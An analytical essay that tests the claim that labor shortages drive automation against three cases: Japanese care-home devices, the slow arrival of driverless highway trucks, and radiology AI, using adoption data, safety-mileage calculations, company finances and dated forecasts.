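Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare surveyed care providers in late 2025 and published the results as *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). The table shows how many residential facilities had adopted each kind of device, how many adopters of all types had since stopped using it, and its average unit cost.

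| Device | Residential facilities that adopted it | Adopters no longer using it | Average price (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors | 47.2% | 1.8% | 250,000 |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.7% | 3,320,000 |
| Lifting aids | 15.8% | 18.7% | 570,000 |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 11.8% | 520,000 |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 18.8% | 390,000 |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 12.8% | 420,000 |

Sensors that let staff monitor residents from another room were in 30 percent of facilities in the 2022 fiscal year and have spread quickly since. They are cheap, and they do one narrow task well enough that almost nobody stops using them. Devices for the heavy and intimate parts of care work have done much worse. Nearly a fifth of the providers that acquired a lifting aid no longer use it, even though lifting frail people strains workers' backs and drives some of them out of the profession.

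Price is part of the problem. Among providers with none of the devices or software in the survey, 68 percent cited the cost of buying them. But among providers that had never applied for a subsidy, 49 percent told the ministry this was because there was no device they wanted. A subsidy lowers *F*, but it cannot help much if the machine does not do the work.

Homes also have less to gain from replacing staff than one would expect from the shortage. The government sets the prices they charge, so they cannot pass on the cost of higher wages. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. The shortage barely raised *w* in the break-even formula. Minimum staffing ratios also limit how many workers a home can replace, whatever equipment it buys. Of the providers using monitoring sensors in 2025, 40 percent had replaced fixed night rounds with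 visits based on residents' condition, but only 3 percent had reduced the number of night staff.

Nursing homes that adopted robots ended up with more workers. Eggleston and colleagues studied several hundred nursing homes in 2017, using differences in the number of robots that prefectures planned to subsidize to isolate the effect of robots. Homes with robots had less trouble keeping staff and employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. Stanford University (2026), where Eggleston works, put the increase in care-worker employment at 28 percent. That figure covers early devices in a single year, and it is valid only if the prefectures' plans had no other link to staffing. If it is roughly right, these robots made care workers easier to keep and more useful to employ. Under the condition in Acemoglu's 2010 paper, labor scarcity does little to encourage such technology.

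### Who adopts, and when

Employers automated quickly in response to scarcity when a machine could do the scarce workers' task for less than their wages and the employers could keep the savings. California's tomato growers met both conditions. Lettuce growers had no machine. AT&T had one, but it saved money only in large cities, and only after years of changes elsewhere in the business. Japanese care homes could buy lifting aids, but these still needed a carer, and rules kept the homes from saving much on staff. The severity of the shortage does not explain the difference, since tomato and lettuce growers lost their workers on the same day.

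Premise 2 is therefore true for machines that already work, but it matters only if premise 3 is also true. Among employers with access to the same working machine, labor scarcity predicts fairly well who will buy it first. It correctly ranks California ahead of Ohio in tomato harvesters, and Germany ahead of the United States in robots. It is a poor predictor of which cities AT&T automated first, because a city's size affected the savings much more than labor scarcity did.

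Labor scarcity alone is a poor guide to when automation will happen. It determined the date for the tomato harvester because the machine had been available for several years and the loss of workers was the last condition to be met. A forecaster in 1960 who knew that the Bracero program would end in 1964 could have predicted mechanized tomato picking to within a year or two. The same reasoning would have failed for lettuce, though the shortage was just as real and just as easy to foresee.

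A forecaster can check which situation applies by asking who would buy the machine tomorrow if wages rose by 10 percent. In the truck example, the buyers would be fleets whose trucks each cover between 83,000 and 100,000 miles a year. In 2016 the same pay rise would have given no fleet a reason to buy Otto's kit, because the truck still needed a driver on board, and paying that driver more would have made it more expensive to run.

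## Driverless trucks and the gap between a demonstration and safe service

In May 2015 Nevada licensed a Daimler truck that could steer itself along a highway. Ten years later, in May 2025, the Pittsburgh company Aurora Innovation began hauling freight in Texas with nobody driving. Forecasters who thought the technology was ready in 2015 had seen a truck do the core task, but they underestimated how much work remained before a company could sell the service.

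### Dated forecasts and their reasons

In *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck* (2015), Santens, a campaigner for a universal basic income, argued that driverless trucks could arrive "at any time" and that massive disruption would start between 2020 and 2030. The trucking industry expected 21 percent more driving jobs by 2020 and more than 100,000 vacancies, so Santens predicted that drivers' pay would rise and companies would want trucks that needed no drivers. He concluded that the technology worked because Google's test cars had driven 1.7 million miles with only 11 accidents, all caused by people. He saw the law as the only real barrier left, and Google's cofounder Sergey Brin thought that barrier could be gone by 2017.

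Santens also reproduced a Morgan Stanley forecast that fully autonomous cars would exist by 2022 and be in mass use by 2026. In 2017, Otto's Lior Ron expected driverless trucks to routinely drive on freeways within ten years. He also spoke of their "broad deployment" by then, according to WonderHowTo's *Otto Cofounder Claims Autonomous Trucks Will Be Taking Over Highways*.

In December 2016 President Obama's economists estimated that automated vehicles threatened 1.3 to 1.7 million heavy-truck driving jobs, but they set no date. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, did set one. In one of its scenarios, up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million professional trucking jobs in the United States and Europe would be redundant by 2030. The forum expected large cost savings and also presented driverless trucks as a remedy for a shortage of drivers.

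| Forecast | Predicted event | Main reason | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, quoted in 2015 | Full autonomy in cars by 2022, mass use by 2026 | Technical progress | Missed |
| Santens, 2015 | Massive disruption starting between 2020 and 2030 | Working technology and savings on pay | Not yet visible |
| White House, 2016 | 1.3 to 1.7 million heavy-truck jobs threatened | Machines could do the driving | No date to score |
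| Otto's Lior Ron, 2017 | Broad deployment by March 2027 | Progress in AI | Service on ten routes, with few trucks |
| International Transport Forum, 2017 | Up to 4.4 million jobs redundant by 2030, in one scenario | Savings, with a shortage as a further benefit | Far behind |
| Costello and Suarez, 2015 | No driverless trucks until well after 2024 | Technology and rules not ready | About right |

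The cautious forecasters generally did better. Costello and Suarez had warned carriers not to count on driverless trucks. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco argued in 2019 that automation threatened perhaps 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs, far fewer than the millions in the headlines, and that truckers do much besides drive. Shladover, however, told Liedtke in 2016 that Otto's goal was probably decades away. That was too pessimistic if the first commercial service counts as reaching the goal, since it began nine years later.

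Santens mentioned in his essay that Daimler planned a decade of testing, and more than a million miles of driving, before it would consider its trucks fit for sale. That was a better clue to the timing than his conclusion, since adding ten years to 2015 gives the year of Aurora's launch. The match is partly luck, because Daimler's truck still needed a driver on board and a different company launched first.

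### Why highways looked easy

Highways have no traffic lights, few pedestrians and clearly marked lanes, and people find driving on them dull. Google's accident record seemed to confirm that they were easier for machines too. Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving program, reported that other drivers had hit its cars eight times in the city, though the cars had driven many more miles on freeways. Santens inferred that driverless trucks would come before driverless cars, because the trucks only had to drive themselves between cities.

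Driverless taxis came first instead. Waymo, which grew out of Google's program, was selling driverless rides in suburban Phoenix in 2020, about five years before Aurora's launch.

Santens compared how often accidents happen, but the harm also depends on how severe each one is. An 80,000-pound truck at 65 miles an hour carries about 135 times the kinetic energy of a 4,000-pound car at 25. For that reason, the roboticist Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, judges highway systems by their potential for catastrophe rather than by how often they succeed.

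A driverless car in a city can usually stop where it is if it cannot handle a situation, but a truck that stops in a highway lane is a hazard and may block several lanes or hide what is behind it.

### Stopping distance and sensing range

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose a loaded truck on a dry road slows by 13 feet per second every second, a car slows by 23, and each needs one second to detect an obstacle and get its brakes working. At 65 miles an hour, or about 95 feet per second, the car stops in roughly 290 feet and the truck in 445. At 25 miles an hour the same truck stops in about 90 feet.

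If rain halves a truck's braking, the truck needs nearly 800 feet to stop, and on a wet 5 percent downhill grade it needs more than 1,000. The software therefore has to recognize a stopped car or a fallen ladder about 11 seconds before the truck would reach it.

Recognizing objects at that distance is hard because the gaps between a sensor's measurements widen with distance. If a laser scanner's beams are a tenth of a degree apart, neighboring beams land about two inches apart at 90 feet, close enough to outline a tire on the road. At 1,000 feet they land 21 inches apart, so the same tire may reflect one beam or none. Cameras and radar help, but each has its own weaknesses in darkness or clutter. Braking hard at every doubtful reflection would be unsafe, because the driver of the truck behind also needs 445 feet to stop.

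Better sensors and software can solve this problem, and largely have, but a demonstration on a clear day, on a road the engineers have already mapped, barely tests whether they have.

Demonstrations also leave out most rare events. Suppose a truck meets a certain awkward situation once in a million miles, perhaps a police officer directing traffic onto the wrong side of the road. A person who drives 100,000 miles a year would meet it about once a decade. A test fleet that covers 440,000 miles would have a 64 percent chance of never meeting it. A fleet of 1,000 trucks that each drive 200,000 miles a year would meet it about four times a week, and the software would have to handle it every time.

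### How many crash-free miles prove a truck safe

Suppose human-driven trucks have a certain kind of accident at a rate of *r* per mile, and a driverless fleet has gone *N* miles without one. If the fleet were only as safe as human drivers, the probability of such a clean record would be e^(−*rN*). To rule that out with 95 percent confidence, the probability must be at most 5 percent, which requires

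*N* ≥ ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

The fleet must therefore drive about three times as far as human drivers go, on average, between accidents.

According to Santens, 330,000 large trucks were in crashes in 2012, and nearly 4,000 people died in those crashes. Large trucks drove about 270 billion miles in the United States that year, which works out to one truck in a crash every 820,000 miles and one death every 68 million miles. To show that it was safer than the average human-driven truck, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 2.5 million miles without a crash, or about 200 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation famous in 2016, when they found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death.

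The requirement grows quickly if anything goes wrong. After one death, the fleet would need about 320 million miles in total. And if the trucks are only 20 percent safer than people, they will have deaths too, and the task is to tell two similar rates apart. The gap between the rates must then exceed the effect of chance, which takes

0.2*D* ≥ 1.645 √(0.8*D*)

where *D* is the number of deaths that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The smallest *D* that satisfies this is about 54, or some 3.7 billion miles, and even then the trucks have only an even chance of passing the test.

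By this standard, the evidence that impressed people in 2015 was almost no help in judging the risk of death. About 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would have a 98 percent chance of covering Google's 1.7 million miles without a death. Google also had people in the cars, ready to take the wheel.

Driverless trucks still have a short record. By June 2026, according to Paxton, Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 driverless miles, which is what four or five human truckers drive in a year. An average human-driven fleet would have about a 58 percent chance of going that far without any crash. Aurora reports zero collisions attributable to its own system. Human truckers would meet that narrower standard even more often, since other motorists cause some of their crashes. The record is enough to rule out a very dangerous truck, but not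 to show that Aurora's trucks are safer than human drivers.

Developers cannot wait for 200 million miles of driving, so they build a *safety case*, a structured argument that the truck is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step from simulations, closed tracks and supervised driving. Kodiak AI, Aurora's main American rival, estimates the probability and severity of failures and uses a simulation tool to search for dangerous situations. It publishes a score for how complete its safety case is. The score was 93 percent in September 2026, according to Kodiak AI (2026), and 99 percent by the end of October, according to *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Kodiak says it will not launch on highways until the case is complete. The score measures how much of its own list of arguments the company has finished, so the truck's safety can only be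 judged from the quality of that list.

A company must also revise its safety case when its trucks change. Aurora moved to new hardware and a new truck model in July 2026, so some of what it learned from its first 440,000 miles may not apply to the new trucks.

### Breakdowns, inspections, transfer hubs and the law

Removing the driver also removes the person who does all the other work on a trip. For example, American rules require the driver of a truck that stops on a highway to set out warning triangles or flares. A driverless truck cannot do this, and Paxton describes the rule as a major obstacle to Aurora's expansion. Aurora's solution is to put warning lights on the truck, which needed regulators' agreement.

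Trucks have to stop at weigh stations and, on long routes, for fuel. Aurora reported in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), a year after its first driverless trips, that it had only recently begun supervised tests of both kinds of stop. Its trucks could by then drive the seven miles of ordinary streets between the highway and its site in Houston.

Otto's 2016 plan kept a driver on board to handle city streets. Other developers proposed *transfer hubs*, yards beside the highway where a driverless truck hands its trailer to a person who drives the last few miles. Hubs make the driving easier but add a fixed cost per trip. At a hypothetical $150 for the local trip and exchange at each end, they add $1.30 a mile to a 230-mile journey and 50 cents a mile to a 600-mile one. Lior Ron, who now works for the self-driving company Waabi, said hubs were at best "crutches for autonomy" (Transport Topics,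 *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment*, 2026). Urmson also wants to deliver straight to customers, which is a larger technical problem than the one Otto set out to solve because the software needs to handle streets as well as highways.

State law was a barrier in some places. Otto ran its first long public test in Nevada because California's rules for self-driving vehicles excluded anything over 10,000 pounds. California kept heavy self-driving trucks out for another decade. According to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, the state issued its first permits to test them to Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed. The suit is against the state's motor vehicle department, as Lockridge (2026) noted in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters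 Challenge Rules*. Aurora must first test with drivers on board.

Texas, however, passed a law in 2017 that allows vehicles on its roads with nobody in them. If the law had been the only obstacle, as Santens thought, driverless freight should have started there soon afterwards, but it took eight years. Driverless trucks don't need federal certification either. Operators certify their own safety, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026). Shladover had expected that developers would have to convince regulators, but in most states they have found it harder to convince themselves, their partners and their insurers.

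Liability is part of the reason. When a driver-assistance system in a car makes a mistake, the person at the wheel can take the blame. With a driverless truck it is less clear who is responsible, as Paxton points out. Aurora's initial contracts settle the matter by having the company hold the operating license, control the trucks and pay for the insurance. From 2027 it plans to move customers to a subscription under which they buy and manage the trucks themselves.

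### Ten years of demonstrations

Uber bought Otto in 2016 for $680 million, according to WonderHowTo. That October, an Otto truck hauled a load of beer about 120 miles down a Colorado highway while its driver sat in the back of the cab. The trip fully met the definition of capability, but Uber could not turn it into a business and closed its truck program in 2018.

In 2019 Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sent a truck along about nine miles of the Florida Turnpike with nobody inside, and used remote drivers for the first and last stretch of a route. The company closed in 2020. In a public explanation, its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, argued that machine learning had failed to live up to investors' hopes because each improvement made the remaining rare cases harder to find and more expensive to learn from. He also complained that investors rewarded new features and took little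 interest in safety work, which is invisible when it succeeds. He blamed the timing as well, including a slump in trucking that had lasted about 18 months.

TuSimple, which had offices in China and the United States, ran a truck with nobody aboard for about 80 miles in Arizona in December 2021. It later left the American market. Waymo shelved its truck program in 2023 to focus on taxis. Paxton also cites Locomation, which shut down, and Embark Trucks, which went public, collapsed in value and became part of another company.

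Kodiak survived by choosing an easier place to drive. Since December 2024, trucks using its software have hauled sand without drivers for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oilfield in Texas and New Mexico. The trucks run at low speeds on routes with little other traffic, so they don't need long distances to stop and they avoid most of the rare events. By the end of September 2026, customers had 37 such trucks, which had completed about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN.

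In early December 2026, Kodiak still had safety drivers in its trucks on highways. It planned to start running trucks with no one aboard for IKEA on Interstate 45 in Texas by the end of the year. Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*, described the company on December 1 as nearing its highway debut.

Aurora began driverless trips in May 2025, but a couple of weeks later the truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora to put an observer back in the cab of its vehicles. The observer did not drive, and Aurora continued to count the miles as driverless, but a fleet that uses observers still has to pay someone to sit in the cab. *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (Transport Topics, 2025) gives the second quarter of 2026 as the planned launch date for trucks with no one in the cab.

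Aurora eventually worked around PACCAR by buying trucks from another maker, International, and having a contractor, Roush, install Aurora's second-generation equipment. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reported the trucks' first runs in July 2026, between Dallas and Houston. PACCAR's chief executive said the same month that the company was not ready to take drivers out of its own trucks.

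### Fleets, prices and losses in 2026

The table shows Aurora's results for the four quarters to June 2026, with money in millions of dollars. Some of the mileage figures come from Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) and *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Most of the money figures come from Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) and *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

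| Quarter | Revenue | Loss | Total driverless miles so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1 | 201 | 100,000 (early October) |
| October to December 2025 | 1 | 206 | 250,000 (January) |
| January to March 2026 | 1 | 222 | |
| April to June 2026 | 2 | 270 | 440,000 (June) |

Aurora lost $748 million in 2024 and $816 million in 2025. It had ten trucks operating in December 2025, reduced the number early in 2026 while it prepared new equipment, and had 25 by late July. Only a handful of the 25 were the new International trucks. By then Aurora had ten driverless routes across the southern states, including a 600-mile run from Fort Worth to El Paso.

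Most of Aurora's paid freight probably still traveled with a safety driver at the wheel. Aurora aims to charge more than $2 a mile for the full service, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). At about that price, its $2 million in revenue would pay for a million miles, more than five times the driverless miles it added between January and June.

Aurora (2026) planned a much larger next step, with 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of December, and Roush was due to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. FleetOwner's *Aurora sees ’27 revenues jumping 150% versus late this year* (2026) reported that Aurora expected that month that its 2027 revenue would be 150 percent above its late-2026 level. Aurora expects about $80 million a year from the 200 trucks if it meets that target, which at $2 a mile means 40 million miles a year. The fleet would then need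 about three weeks to cover the 2.5 million miles required for a first real comparison of crash rates, and five years to cover the 200 million required to compare death rates.

Whether Ron's 2017 forecast is correct now depends almost entirely on how its wording is read. Aurora was running regular paid service on several long routes well before the March 2027 deadline, which fits the forecast that trucks would "routinely" cruise the freeways, if trucks with an observer aboard count. But 200 trucks would be one in 4,000 of the long-haul tractor-trailers that Costello and Suarez counted in 2015, too few to call broad deployment.

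Cost explains much of the delay between the first driverless service and widespread use. According to Axios, analysts at Goldman Sachs put the cost of a driverless truck at about $8.60 a mile in 2026, while a research group linked to the trucking industry puts a human-driven truck at $2.26. Goldman expects the driverless truck to become cheaper than the human-driven one in 2028 and to cost as little as $2 a mile by 2035.

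Equipment accounts for little of that $8.60. Sensors and computers add $125,000 to $150,000 to a truck that costs about $200,000 without them. Aurora designed its new kit to last a million miles, and over that distance even $150,000 comes to 15 cents a mile. Most of the rest is presumably the cost of engineers, support staff and test drivers, spread over the few miles a small fleet drives. Those costs per mile should fall steeply as fleets grow, which gives some reason to take Goldman's forecast seriously. But operators need large fleets to become cheap and need to be cheap to win large orders, so somebody has to cover their losses in the meantime.

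Bot Auto, a small company led by TuSimple's founder Xiaodi Hou, says it has already passed that point on one route. In the spring of 2026, it hauled its first commercial load with nobody aboard 230 miles between Houston and Dallas, at a cost of $1.89 a mile by its own calculation. That is about $85 less for the trip than the average human-driven truck. Two transfer hubs at the invented price above would cost more than three times that saving, so the result depends on driving from door to door or close to it.

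Kodiak sells its software by subscription, and its revenue is similar in scale to Aurora's. Kodiak took in $3 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier (Wallace, 2026, *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*).

### Whether scarcity set the date

The shortage of drivers did not determine when driverless trucks arrived. The estimated shortage peaked in 2021, when no company was selling driverless highway freight. Waymo and TuSimple withdrew during the freight slump that followed. Aurora launched its driverless service in May 2025, before the slump had ended, when few fleets were complaining of a driver shortage.

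This fits premise 3 better than premise 2. Aurora launched in May 2025, when it considered its safety case complete, and the labor market did not make that a more attractive time to launch than May 2021.

Supporters of the argument that labor shortages drive automation can reply that the effect is delayed. In their view, years of talk about missing drivers persuaded investors that the market was large, and developers spent the investors' money on the sensors and software that were ready in 2025. The dates partly support this. TuSimple, Embark and Aurora all went public in 2021, the record year for the shortage, and Aurora spent heavily through the slump that followed.

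2021 was a boom year for new share listings of every kind, and investors put even more money into self-driving taxis, though nobody claimed there was a shortage of taxi drivers to justify it. The prospect of saving a driver's pay was enough to attract investors in both cases. The truck driver shortage may still have attracted extra investment, perhaps enough to bring the launch of driverless trucks forward by a year or two. Nobody can measure this effect, because there is no comparable trucking industry with plenty of drivers. Even a generous estimate of it would not give forecasters a launch date, since money raised in 2021 could have produced a safe truck in 2023 or in 2030, depending on how many rare cases the engineers still had to solve. Starsky, Embark and TuSimple raised money from the same kind of investors and never produced one.

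The labor-shortage argument may hold up better from now on, because drivers became scarce again in 2026 with working driverless trucks on the road. In April the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines signed a memorandum to add 500 Aurora-equipped trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028, and Aurora says customers have reserved all 200 trucks it plans to run by the end of 2026. Fleets that cannot find drivers now have a machine they can buy, as tomato growers did in 1964. Whether they buy it in large numbers will depend on how soon it costs less than $2.26 a mile on routes where no observer has to ride along.

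## Radiology and the difference between a task and a job

The truck example shows how long a machine can take to become safe enough to sell. Premise 4 concerns the next step, in which a machine that does a job's core task is supposed to replace the job. The best-known test of this premise is radiology, the branch of medicine in which doctors interpret X-rays and other images. By the late 2010s software could match radiologists at some image-reading tasks, and the shortage of radiologists has been harder to dispute than the shortage of truck drivers.

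### Two forecasts, from opposite starting points

In October 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, and added that "we've got plenty of radiologists already" (Smith, 2025, *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*). According to DOTmed, his reason was that the software could get far more experience than any doctor.

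This was a forecast from capability. Someone arguing from scarcity would have begun with too few radiologists, and Hinton began with enough of them.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, thought Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction about a task but not to give the advice about a job. In their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and two coauthors listed work that people would still do even if machines read images well, including choosing which image to take, using images during procedures and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists would do this work.

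Hinton's five-year deadline passed in October 2021 and his ten-year deadline in October 2026, although the 30 percent margin that Mullins allowed would extend the longer one to 2029. Whether Hinton was right depends on which claim is judged. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, which beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, so the original claim came true early on narrow tasks. In an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), Hinton remembered having predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans, which is a much stronger claim and was wrong.

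A 2019 forecast by the consultancy Oliver Wyman did start from a labor shortage. In *How An Infusion Of Tech Will Reverse The Worker Crisis*, Mikuckis, Lingampally and colleagues expected American health care to be short of more than 731,000 workers by 2025. They wrote that this deficit would make AI a question "not of if (or even when) but of how fast", and predicted that AI would "fill" the equivalent of nearly 2,500 radiology jobs by that year.

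They did not expect doctors to lose their jobs, and said that talk of robots replacing doctors missed the point. They based their number on saved time. They counted 27,500 practicing radiologists, so filling 2,500 jobs meant saving each of them about 9 percent of their working hours, or about 18 percent for each user if only half used AI.

### Pay, posts and the use of AI

Radiology grew by nearly every measure. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that American programs offered 1,449 training places in 2025, a third more than in 2010. The same calculation using AuntMinnie's (2026) figures for this year's intake gives 1,513. Programs filled about 98 percent of the places in diagnostic radiology, although Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) noted fewer applicants than the year before.

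Radiologists' average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025, according to Stempniak's *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. Only cardiologists got a bigger rise. The pay figure comes from a Medscape survey of about 177 radiologists, and Medscape had to correct the previous year's results (Stempniak, 2025, *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty*). Still, a gain of roughly 60 percent since 2015 is too large for survey error to explain.

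The table also uses counts from Imaging Technology News (2024) of doctors enrolled with Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. The British figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every radiology department in the country replied.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Training places, United States | 1,090 (2010) | 1,513 (2026) |
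| Radiologists enrolled with Medicare | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) |
| American radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| Average American pay | about $350,000 (2015) | $571,000 (2025) |
| British departments using AI | 69% (2024) | 75% (2025) |

The number of radiologists has barely kept up with the population, partly because more of them are leaving. According to the American College of Radiology, 2.5 percent quit practice in 2022, up from 1.1 percent in 2014. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a job board counted 4,333 openings in the first quarter of 2026, and that employers took 130 days on average to fill one. Some openings may appear twice because both hospitals and recruiters advertise them.

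This looks like the lasting kind of shortage that Arrow and Capron described. Demand keeps growing, training takes five or six years, and the number of training places limits how many people can start. Pay has risen, as the economists' test requires. The British evidence is weaker than it first appears. The college says the country has 32 percent fewer senior radiologists than it needs, but 38 percent of departments had a hiring freeze in 2025. A hospital with a hiring freeze may need more doctors, but it isn't trying to employ them at the going wage.

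Premise 1 therefore held for Mikuckis and colleagues, at least in the United States. AI also spread. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way, and Antonopoulos reports 91 percent at one network of 20 imaging centers. The Mayo Clinic runs more than 250 AI models in its radiology department. The department has grown from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

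Judging from the available figures, AI does not seem to have filled 2,500 jobs, though this is hard to establish. One AI tool at Mayo saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney exam, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). The company Rad AI says its software, which drafts the conclusions of reports, saves close to an hour a shift. If half of all radiologists saved an hour in a ten-hour shift, that would be 5 percent of the profession's time, a little over half of what the forecast required. In Britain, only 13 percent of the departments that use AI to help interpret images say it has reduced their workload, while 15 percent say it has increased it.

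### Models that answer one question

A radiologist looking at a chest scan checks the lungs, heart, ribs, spine and everything else in view. Most radiology models detect one finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules on a CT scan. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a radiologist would have to run dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60 percent of models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

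Adding models also adds false alarms. Suppose a hospital runs 50 models on every scan, and each one correctly clears 95 percent of the patients who do not have the disease it looks for. The chance that a healthy patient triggers no false alarms is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. On average, the radiologist has to investigate two or three false alarms per healthy patient.

Rare diseases make this worse. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, and a model catches 95 percent of cases but also flags 5 percent of healthy patients, 10,000 scans produce 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The radiologist must look at all 590. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs an AI center at Stanford, told Imaging Technology News that detection tools can slow radiology down for this reason (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). A British radiologist who uses AI for stroke scans complained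 to the Royal College about having to check the AI's findings, often concluding that they were wrong, and then explaining why in the report.

A model can beat radiologists on average and still not make them redundant. Langlotz gives the example of software that finds 95 percent of lung nodules while radiologists find 90 percent. If the two missed nodules independently, together they would miss only one in 200. A hospital that used only the software would miss one in 20. But the pair does this well only if the radiologist accepts the software's correct findings and rejects its mistakes, and people don't do that reliably.

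### Accuracy lost at new hospitals

Software often does worse at a hospital that did not supply its training images. Mousa reports drops of as much as 20 percentage points. A model that caught 90 percent of cases at the hospital that supplied its images might catch 70 percent elsewhere, and so miss three times as many patients.

A model that reads X-rays well at one hospital may do worse at another, partly because it can learn things about the first hospital that have nothing to do with the disease. If staff X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model can score well by recognizing pictures from that machine. At a hospital that uses the portable machine for everybody, that clue doesn't help. Scanners, settings and the way doctors record a diagnosis also vary between hospitals.

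Developers choose training images that experts agree on and leave out blurred or badly angled ones, so the models train mostly on easy cases. In 2022 researchers found that a pneumonia model performed poorly when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it. Another model labels surgical staples as bleeding because the metal leaves bright streaks on the image. Children, women and ethnic minorities are also underrepresented in the training data.

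Regulators' tests do not always catch these problems. Among the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested on data from a single hospital. Every hospital that buys a tool must therefore recheck it on its own patients. Like a truck's test on a road its engineers have already mapped, a test at one hospital shows capability under familiar conditions but is little evidence of reliability elsewhere.

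### Computer-aided mammography

Radiology had already been through one wave of automation when Hinton spoke. In the 1990s companies developed software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In trials, radiologists using the software were more accurate than radiologists working alone. The FDA approved it in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists about $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms.

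The software did not help in ordinary practice. Researchers studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancers. A later review of many studies found that the software raised the number of women called back for more tests by 10 percent without raising the number of cancers detected. In the same review, adding a second human reader increased the number of cancers found and slightly reduced callbacks.

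The software changed how doctors read mammograms. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without the marks found 68 percent. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, perhaps because the doctors took the absence of a mark as a sign that the film was clean.

Medicare stopped paying extra for use of the software in 2018. For the previous 17 years, the payment had been a reason to use it whether or not it worked, so high adoption was not evidence that it replaced anyone's labor. A forecast of fewer radiologists based on adoption reaching 74 percent would have been wrong, because the software added a step to the task without removing the doctor's work.

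Today's software is far better than that of 1998, but the older evidence is mainly about how people behave when a machine assists them, which is still a problem. Knowable describes a more recent study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing wrong predictions from AI.

### Approval, liability and payment

Software that worked without a radiologist would avoid the problem of how doctors react to it, but the FDA sets much stricter requirements for such software. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that it performs about as well as tools already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject any image it can't read reliably, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

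IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few tools the FDA has cleared to work alone. In 2019, Mikuckis and colleagues used it as an example of how AI would free eye doctors' time. The tool accepts only adults not already diagnosed with that damage. It needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, centered on a particular part of the retina. If glare or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. Few radiologists spend their days on a task this narrow and uniform.

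Insurers are wary too. Mistakes in diagnosis account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers are cautious because a thousand radiologists mostly make different mistakes at different times, while a thousand hospitals running the same faulty program would all make the same mistake at once. IDx-DR's maker dealt with the problem by agreeing to pay for damage caused by the software's errors if clinics follow the rules for its use.

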